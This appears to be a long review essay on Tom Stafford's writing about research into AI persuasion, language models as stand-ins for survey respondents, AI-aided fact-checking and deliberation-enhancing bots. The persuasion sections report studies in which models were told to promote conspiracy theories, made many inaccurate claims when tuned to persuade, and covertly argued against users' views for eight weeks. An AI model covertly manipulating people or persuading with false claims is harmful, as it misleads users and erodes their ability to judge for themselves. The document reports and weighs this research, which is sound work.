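Stafford concludes that "dialogue is more persuasive than broadcast", but in the next paragraph he says that the models "didn't unambiguously outperform a static message". The *Science* study supports the first statement. A 200-word message by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and the effect of a conversation with it was 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation was 3.6 points larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 people, in which models also outperformed standard campaign adverts.

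Brand and Stafford's 2022 experiment on vaccine attitudes found no advantage for a chatbot over static text, but that chatbot followed a script, so it couldn't answer objections its authors hadn't foreseen. The studies also differ in how much people read. Conversations in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for a model to make many more points than fit into 200 words. A fair test of dialogue would compare a conversation with a text that makes as many claims.

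In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) made the importance of quantity clearer. The study set AI against expert persuaders and analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

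| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters typically took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

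The canvassers also competed with AI to raise money for Save the Children, for which their firm had collected more than £800,000. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something neutral, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p and talking to AI raised it by 21p. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later.

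In December, Stafford had written that models would disrupt persuasion by making conversation, the usual human method, available on a vast scale, not through anything like "superhuman" ability. In the ordinary sense of "superhuman", he was soon wrong, at least about text, since none of the 275 people in the main comparisons had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. His explanation held up better, because the tie at human speed suggests that the AI uses the same methods as a good debater and gets through far more material, which is still a large advantage.

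Stafford replied on 22 June in a post called "AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Panic?" In the passages quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he calls fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". He argues that because persuasion needs evidence, what people come to believe must "ultimately ground out on what can reasonably be claimed about reality". He adds that people are naturally sceptical and can decline to listen.

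### Do the facts have to be true?

Fact-checkers and a language model rated 81 percent of the claims models made in the *Science* study as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

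The models do not seem to have persuaded people by lying. When the researchers compared all the conditions in the study and accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers think inaccuracy is probably a side effect of trying to say more. Stafford remarks that this sounds like the formal definition of bullshit, which is talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

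So false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, which is a serious problem for Stafford's argument. If listeners respond to the number of points and can't tell which are false, a campaign with five true points can catch up with an opponent who has twenty by inventing fifteen. Lying would then help most when the facts favour the other side, which is when Stafford's argument depends on the facts limiting persuaders.

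The 2026 study suggests that listeners do have this weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Other findings were somewhat reassuring for Stafford. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of arguments in favour. The models also became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them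 to give only accurate information.

Sticking to the facts limits what a persuader can say more than it limits the conclusion they can argue for, particularly in politics, where much depends on which facts they choose to mention. Lin's chatbots moved some voters towards Harris and others towards Trump, and there are true things to say in favour of both candidates.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener. Both would be reasonable ways to change one's mind. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations, and "good news for human reasonableness" fits the first two much better than the third.

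### Does trust correct itself?

Stafford anticipates much of this. In the December post he describes a pessimistic future in which each side hunts for convenient facts, invents them when it can't find any, and then tries to capture the institutions that produce facts. He thinks something like this already happens, but that it hasn't destroyed the value of facts. His main defence is that the people in these experiments gave the models the benefit of the doubt. If models start pushing lies, he expects people to stop doing so and the models to lose their power to persuade.

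A reader objected in the comments that people may not learn to distrust a bad source if it seems to be on their side. Someone who divides sources into good and bad, and fears the bad ones, may believe the good ones even when they say something implausible. A corrupted model could therefore keep its audience by attacking their enemies. Stafford suggested, and the reader agreed, that they differed only about how much trust would survive. Stafford also asked how anyone could estimate that.

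That concession matters more than its friendly tone suggests. Stafford's optimism is reasonable if people quickly lose trust in an unreliable model. But if they lose it slowly, or if only the model's opponents lose it, what persuades people can be far from true. Researchers could test this by having people talk regularly to models with different error rates, telling some participants afterwards which claims were false, and measuring how far the next conversation changed their views. The study should include models that share the participants' politics.

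People can lower their trust only if they discover the errors, and the evidence on this point looks worst for Stafford. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who had talked to the model promoting a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than people who had talked to the one debunking it. A false statistic about immigration is also harder to notice than a faulty kettle, and people who hear one may never find out it was false.

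People may also be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from another person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

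Warning people about persuasion offers some hope. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a plain label had little effect, but that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its influence on all 60 British policy issues in the study. This supports Stafford's belief that people are naturally sceptical, provided that something prompts them to use that scepticism, which a persuader who hides its purpose would not do.

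### Attention and power

Conversations in the expert study lasted a median of 14 minutes. In his June reply, Stafford also says he suspects that this is a lot more sincere attention than most people give to opposing views in daily life. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

An experiment from November 2026 gives this argument its best support so far. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question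 about the policy. The open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, so this doesn't show that hidden persuasion is weak minute for minute. The open conversation also came last, so its effect may not have had time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Still, Velez and colleagues' study was much closer to ordinary life than a paid debate is, and they conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world.

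Stafford should be careful about dismissing 0.034 standard deviations, though. It is only a little smaller than the drop in hostility between parties that impressed him in Stray's experiment with social media feeds. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could shift a lot of opinions by that amount without paying canvassers the £140 an hour that Hackenburg's team paid.

Stafford assumes that people will hear the other side, which would give some protection against this, but only if the other side can afford an equally good persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the richest corporations, campaigns and states may get the best systems. Cheap AI could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by having it choose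 among draft replies. This method would make persuasive AI available to more people, including those who want a model without a large company's safeguards.

Equal access would still leave the companies that build the models with a great deal of power, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. Two rival campaigns could pay the same price for a model that argued well for one and refused to help the other. Stafford's comparison with books doesn't resolve this problem, because no publisher has ever controlled so much of what people read. Yet the same power can protect people from lies. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 refuse to promote conspiracy theories, and Costello and colleagues found that it refused almost every such request.

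## Language models as stand-ins for people and as aids to reasoning

Persuasion experiments need thousands of paid participants, and some companies now offer to replace them with language models. A market researcher can describe a product to a model, tell it to answer as a retired teacher from Leeds, and repeat this for as many imaginary customers as the budget allows. One such company, Simile, says it is developing "a foundation model that predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". In *Predicting human behaviour* (July 2026), Stafford argued that these surrogates will be useless in new situations, where companies and pollsters most want them.

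### Recall, interpolation and extrapolation

Most of the post reports a talk by Dokyun Lee of Boston University. Lee simplifies prediction to working out what outcome Y will follow in situation X. A model that has already seen X only has to recall the outcome. If X lies between situations it has seen, it can interpolate. If X lies outside their range, it has to extrapolate. Lee calls prediction within the observed data "trivial", and thinks we can't infer anything about a model's ability to extrapolate from its success at recall and interpolation.

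A small example shows why. Suppose someone has observed three points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and is considering two formulas:

y = 2x

y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term in the longer formula is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3, so both formulas fit the data perfectly.

| x | Task | Shorter formula | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recall | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | Interpolation | 5 | 4.625 |
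| 4 | Extrapolation | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | Extrapolation | 20 | 524 |

The three points aren't enough to determine which formula is right. Knowing that x is a number of tins and y is their total price at £2 each would help, because that is a causal model, an account of what produces the data. Lee's example is physics, where the same mechanics applies to a ball kicked in New York and a rocket fired from Malindi in Kenya. He argues that language models capture the data but not the principles behind it, so they have nothing to carry over to a new situation.

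But someone who had never heard of the tins could pick y = 2x because it looked simpler, and would be right at every x. A prediction made without a causal model can still be right, though it is hard to know whether to trust it.

Lee has further reasons for doubt. Nobody can check a prediction about a new situation in advance, because if the data existed the situation wouldn't be new. High scores on standard tests may mislead, since a model's training data, which covers much of the internet, probably includes many of the tests and their answers. Models are also brittle, meaning that a trivial change in the wording of a question can reverse the answer.

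Lee and his co-authors had already found several of these problems in an experiment, reported in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024). They used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 does best by asking for 19, which brings in 39. A player who expects 19 does best by asking for 18, and so on. People typically ask for 17, which takes three steps of reasoning.

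The researchers ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models. The more advanced ones, apart from GPT-3.5, mostly asked for 19 or 20. Two Claude models sometimes reversed the bonus rule. Translating the instructions into Chinese, or telling a model to play as a rational person, changed the answers although the rules stayed the same. Most of the models could recite the rules of a more famous game that tests the same skill, but they could almost never recite the rules of this one. Their good results on the famous game may therefore be partly due to memorization. Only GPT-4o came close enough to the human pattern to pass a statistical test, and only after the researchers had trained it on the human answers.

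These models all came out in 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would surely understand the rules, but they wouldn't necessarily be better surrogates, because a model that reasons further than people do also predicts poorly what people will ask for.

People are difficult to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. They differ from each other, and they adapt, so a poll published on Monday may affect how people vote on Thursday. Stafford goes beyond Lee here and applies the critique to all of psychology. He thinks any model of past behaviour will have limited value in new circumstances unless it explains why people do what they do. This fits the middle ground, on which we also need to know what people were trying to do before judging their mistakes. But it weakens the case against surrogates in particular. If psychologists face the same limits, it is more useful to compare surrogates with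 psychologists than with Newton.

### Are surrogates useless?

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and 119 researchers with the results of an experiment. In the experiment, 7,665 people from 23 countries rated men and women who did or didn't react angrily to an incident at work on six traits, including competence and warmth. This gave 24 effects of anger, one for each combination of trait, target gender and rater gender. GPT-4 was almost certainly not reproducing the results from its training data, which ended in September 2021, because nobody had published them when it made its forecasts. Its average forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the researchers' and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

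The task was easier than it sounds. Gender turned out to matter little, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which traits anger affects most. The average forecasts of two groups of students, made without any help, had correlations of 0.92 and 0.84. GPT-4's match with the experts is good evidence that it can do more than recall, but psychologists had been writing about anger at work for years, so it may only have interpolated from their work.

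A broader study covers 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The economist Steve Bickley explains that Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked how they would answer under each experimental condition. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for experiments that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone.

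This is the best evidence against calling language-model surrogates "useless", because it tests the kind Lee criticises on results that couldn't have been in their training data. A charity with ten possible messages could reasonably use GPT-4 to choose three for a proper trial, but it shouldn't use the model to decide whether the best message is worth paying for. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still help propagandists choose the most damaging ones from an existing set, which human campaigners seem to do poorly.

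Surrogates have a more mixed record on surveys. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, describes simulated respondents, built from interviews with real people, that reproduced those people's answers to a long-running American survey almost as consistently as the people themselves did when they took it again. That is impressive, but a familiar survey and a long interview are close to ideal conditions for interpolation. Madden also cites studies in which simulated answers varied much less than human ones. A company can't learn from a correct average whether a tenth of its customers will hate a new product. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated respondents sometimes approximate people but are unreliable, and looks at ways to combine model predictions with human data instead. Jacy Anthis,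 a researcher whose work features in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, is optimistic about simulations but accepts that they generalise poorly to new settings.

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of leaked answers because the events haven't happened yet. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In 2026 they still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with outstanding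 forecasting records, but it relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024.

The tournaments show that people can validate predictions about unseen cases by waiting for the outcomes. A long record of success is a reason to trust the next forecast of the same kind, as with the weather. But most tournament questions aren't about how people will react to something new. One in the spring round asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and a bot can make a fairly good forecast of that from previous quarters. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can imitate the customers for a product that nobody has seen.

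Some of Stafford's readers also thought he had gone too far. One pointed out that good models of crowds already exist, and couldn't see why language models wouldn't improve them. Stafford replied that crowds are predictable because people in them have few options and move rather like particles. He agreed that nothing mysterious about people makes them impossible to model, and that language models could help refine existing methods. He said he objected to using a general model with a persona and perhaps a little extra training.

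Another reader asked whether the average of 100 simulated people is really worse than the average of 100 real ones. Stafford answered that averages are the easier part, and that Lee had presented evidence that surrogates are bad at reproducing variation and individual behaviour, though Stafford hadn't checked Lee's references. He proposed testing every model of human behaviour, whether or not it uses AI, on cases that weren't used to build it. A third reader argued that companies mostly use surrogates to imitate surveys and focus groups, which are themselves poor guides to what people will do, so even a perfect imitation would be a poor guide too.

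Stafford's replies are more convincing than the post's conclusion. Novelty comes in degrees, and a new crisp flavour at a new price mostly combines things people have written about before, so surrogates can be useful there, especially for ranking options. Lee's warning is much stronger for something like the first weeks of a pandemic, because nobody could say beforehand which past cases to compare it with. Human experts would struggle too, but they could at least ask people.

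### Checking facts

Stafford is much keener on AI that helps people reason than on AI that replaces them. In the December 2025 issue about persuasion, he recommended an essay by Mike Caulfield, *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*. Caulfield has spent fifteen years teaching students to check facts, and the essay's example is a mistake by professional fact-checkers.

PolitiFact had reported that Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, was apparently wrong to say that the physics prize is traditionally presented first at the Nobel ceremony. Caulfield gave Grokipedia's sentence to Claude along with Deep Background, a 3,500-word set of instructions he had written for investigating claims. Claude concluded that Grokipedia was right. The medicine prize comes first when the winners are announced, but physics comes first at the ceremony, and PolitiFact seems to have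 mixed up the two. Caulfield confirmed the order from the programme and a video of the event. PolitiFact then checked with the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

Caulfield draws three lessons. People shouldn't dismiss every AI error as a "hallucination", because many come from muddled or unreliable sources that a reader can trace. They should use AI to raise questions they hadn't thought of, which Stafford calls "a fairly decisive advantage". And journalists should pay for a good model. The free version of Google's AI Mode made the same mistake as PolitiFact when Caulfield tried it, while the paid version got the answer right.

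This is a single case, and Caulfield probably would not have written about it if Claude had been wrong. An expert with a carefully tested prompt will also get better results from a model than most people do. But his method has an important advantage over using a model as a surrogate for people, because it leads to a document or video that anyone can check. That matters more because models made many false claims when researchers told them to persuade.

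Stafford has also strongly endorsed the researcher Advait Sarkar's vision of AI, in an issue subtitled "Tools for Thought". His own use of AI is modest. He says at the end of the July post that he writes all the words and thinks all the thoughts himself. He asked Gemini to check his spelling and grammar, and Claude to make the plots.

### Group discussion, with and without a bot

Stafford's research group has a more ambitious use in mind, described in *Reasoning in groups, with human and artificial agents* (Stafford, 2026), the slides for a talk at Cambridge in May. A "DEliBot", or deliberation-enhancing bot, joins a group and asks questions such as "what did everybody put?" or "why do you think that?", whereas an ordinary chatbot completes a task for someone. A DEliBot needn't know anything about the subject.

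The slides include a study of 213 disagreements between Wikipedia editors, half of which escalated. The quality of the arguments, on a scale from name-calling to refuting the central point, was only weakly related to whether the editors settled the dispute. Disputes that didn't escalate were more likely to include moves that helped people work together, such as asking a question or suggesting a compromise. A bot could help by making these moves, even if it has no arguments of its own.

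In *DeliData* (2021), Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos had 500 small groups attempt the Wason card puzzle to find out how discussion helps. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose the vowel and the even number, a wrong answer that the same researchers call "the Lure" in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024). The right cards are the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind an odd number would break the rule. Working alone, 11 percent of people got it right, and 33 percent did after a discussion. This is a big improvement, but well short of the usual claim that most people solve the puzzle in groups. A small pilot with university volunteers came closer, with correct answers rising from 19 to 57 percent.

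In 43.8 percent of the groups that reached the correct answer, nobody had found it alone, so those groups did more than copy their cleverest member. However, some people might have improved just by trying again, and the study had no comparison group that tried again without talking.

Discussion helped less reliably in chess, perhaps because it is harder to prove that a move is best. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) asked groups to choose among five moves that a chess program had ranked. Choosing the best move scored 1, the second best 1/2, the third best 1/3 and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552 after discussion, but of 321 discussions, 157 improved the group's score, 50 left it unchanged and 114 made it worse. In 52 cases the group chose the best move although only a minority had picked it before the discussion, while in 60 cases at least one member started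 with the best move and the group settled on another.

Groups gained more when some members had started with much better answers than others. Disagreement alone about which move to play had no detectable benefit. In 19 discussions, the group settled on a better move than any member had proposed alone. People in those discussions tended to reason for longer, use more tentative phrases such as "maybe" and agree less readily. Nineteen cases are too few to base a bot's design on, but they suggest that a bot should slow down agreement.

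Zhu and colleagues also tested whether language models can choose helpful contributions to a discussion. They showed three models 60 moments from the chess discussions, each just before someone made a helpful contribution, and asked which of six kinds of contribution should come next, such as giving a reason or asking for one. The best model matched the person's choice 35 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A different kind of contribution might have helped just as much, so a low score doesn't prove that the models would run a discussion badly.

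A better test is to put a bot into real groups. Stafford's slides report that a DEliBot "works!" on the Wason puzzle but give no figures. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Jooyoung Lee and including Stafford tried one on a harder problem. They gave 49 freelancers 14 news articles, each with one paragraph written by a language model and two by people, and asked them to find the model's paragraph. The freelancers worked alone first, then discussed the same articles in 20 groups, half of which had a bot.

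| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without the bot | 45.83% | 54.76% |
| Groups with the bot | 48.86% | 57.43% |

The groups with the bot finished 2.67 points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had been 3.03 points ahead before they met the bot, so they gained slightly less from discussion than the others. With only ten groups on each side, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The bot did seem to improve the conversations, as people took part more evenly and gave more reasons, but it didn't make them noticeably better at finding the machine's paragraph.
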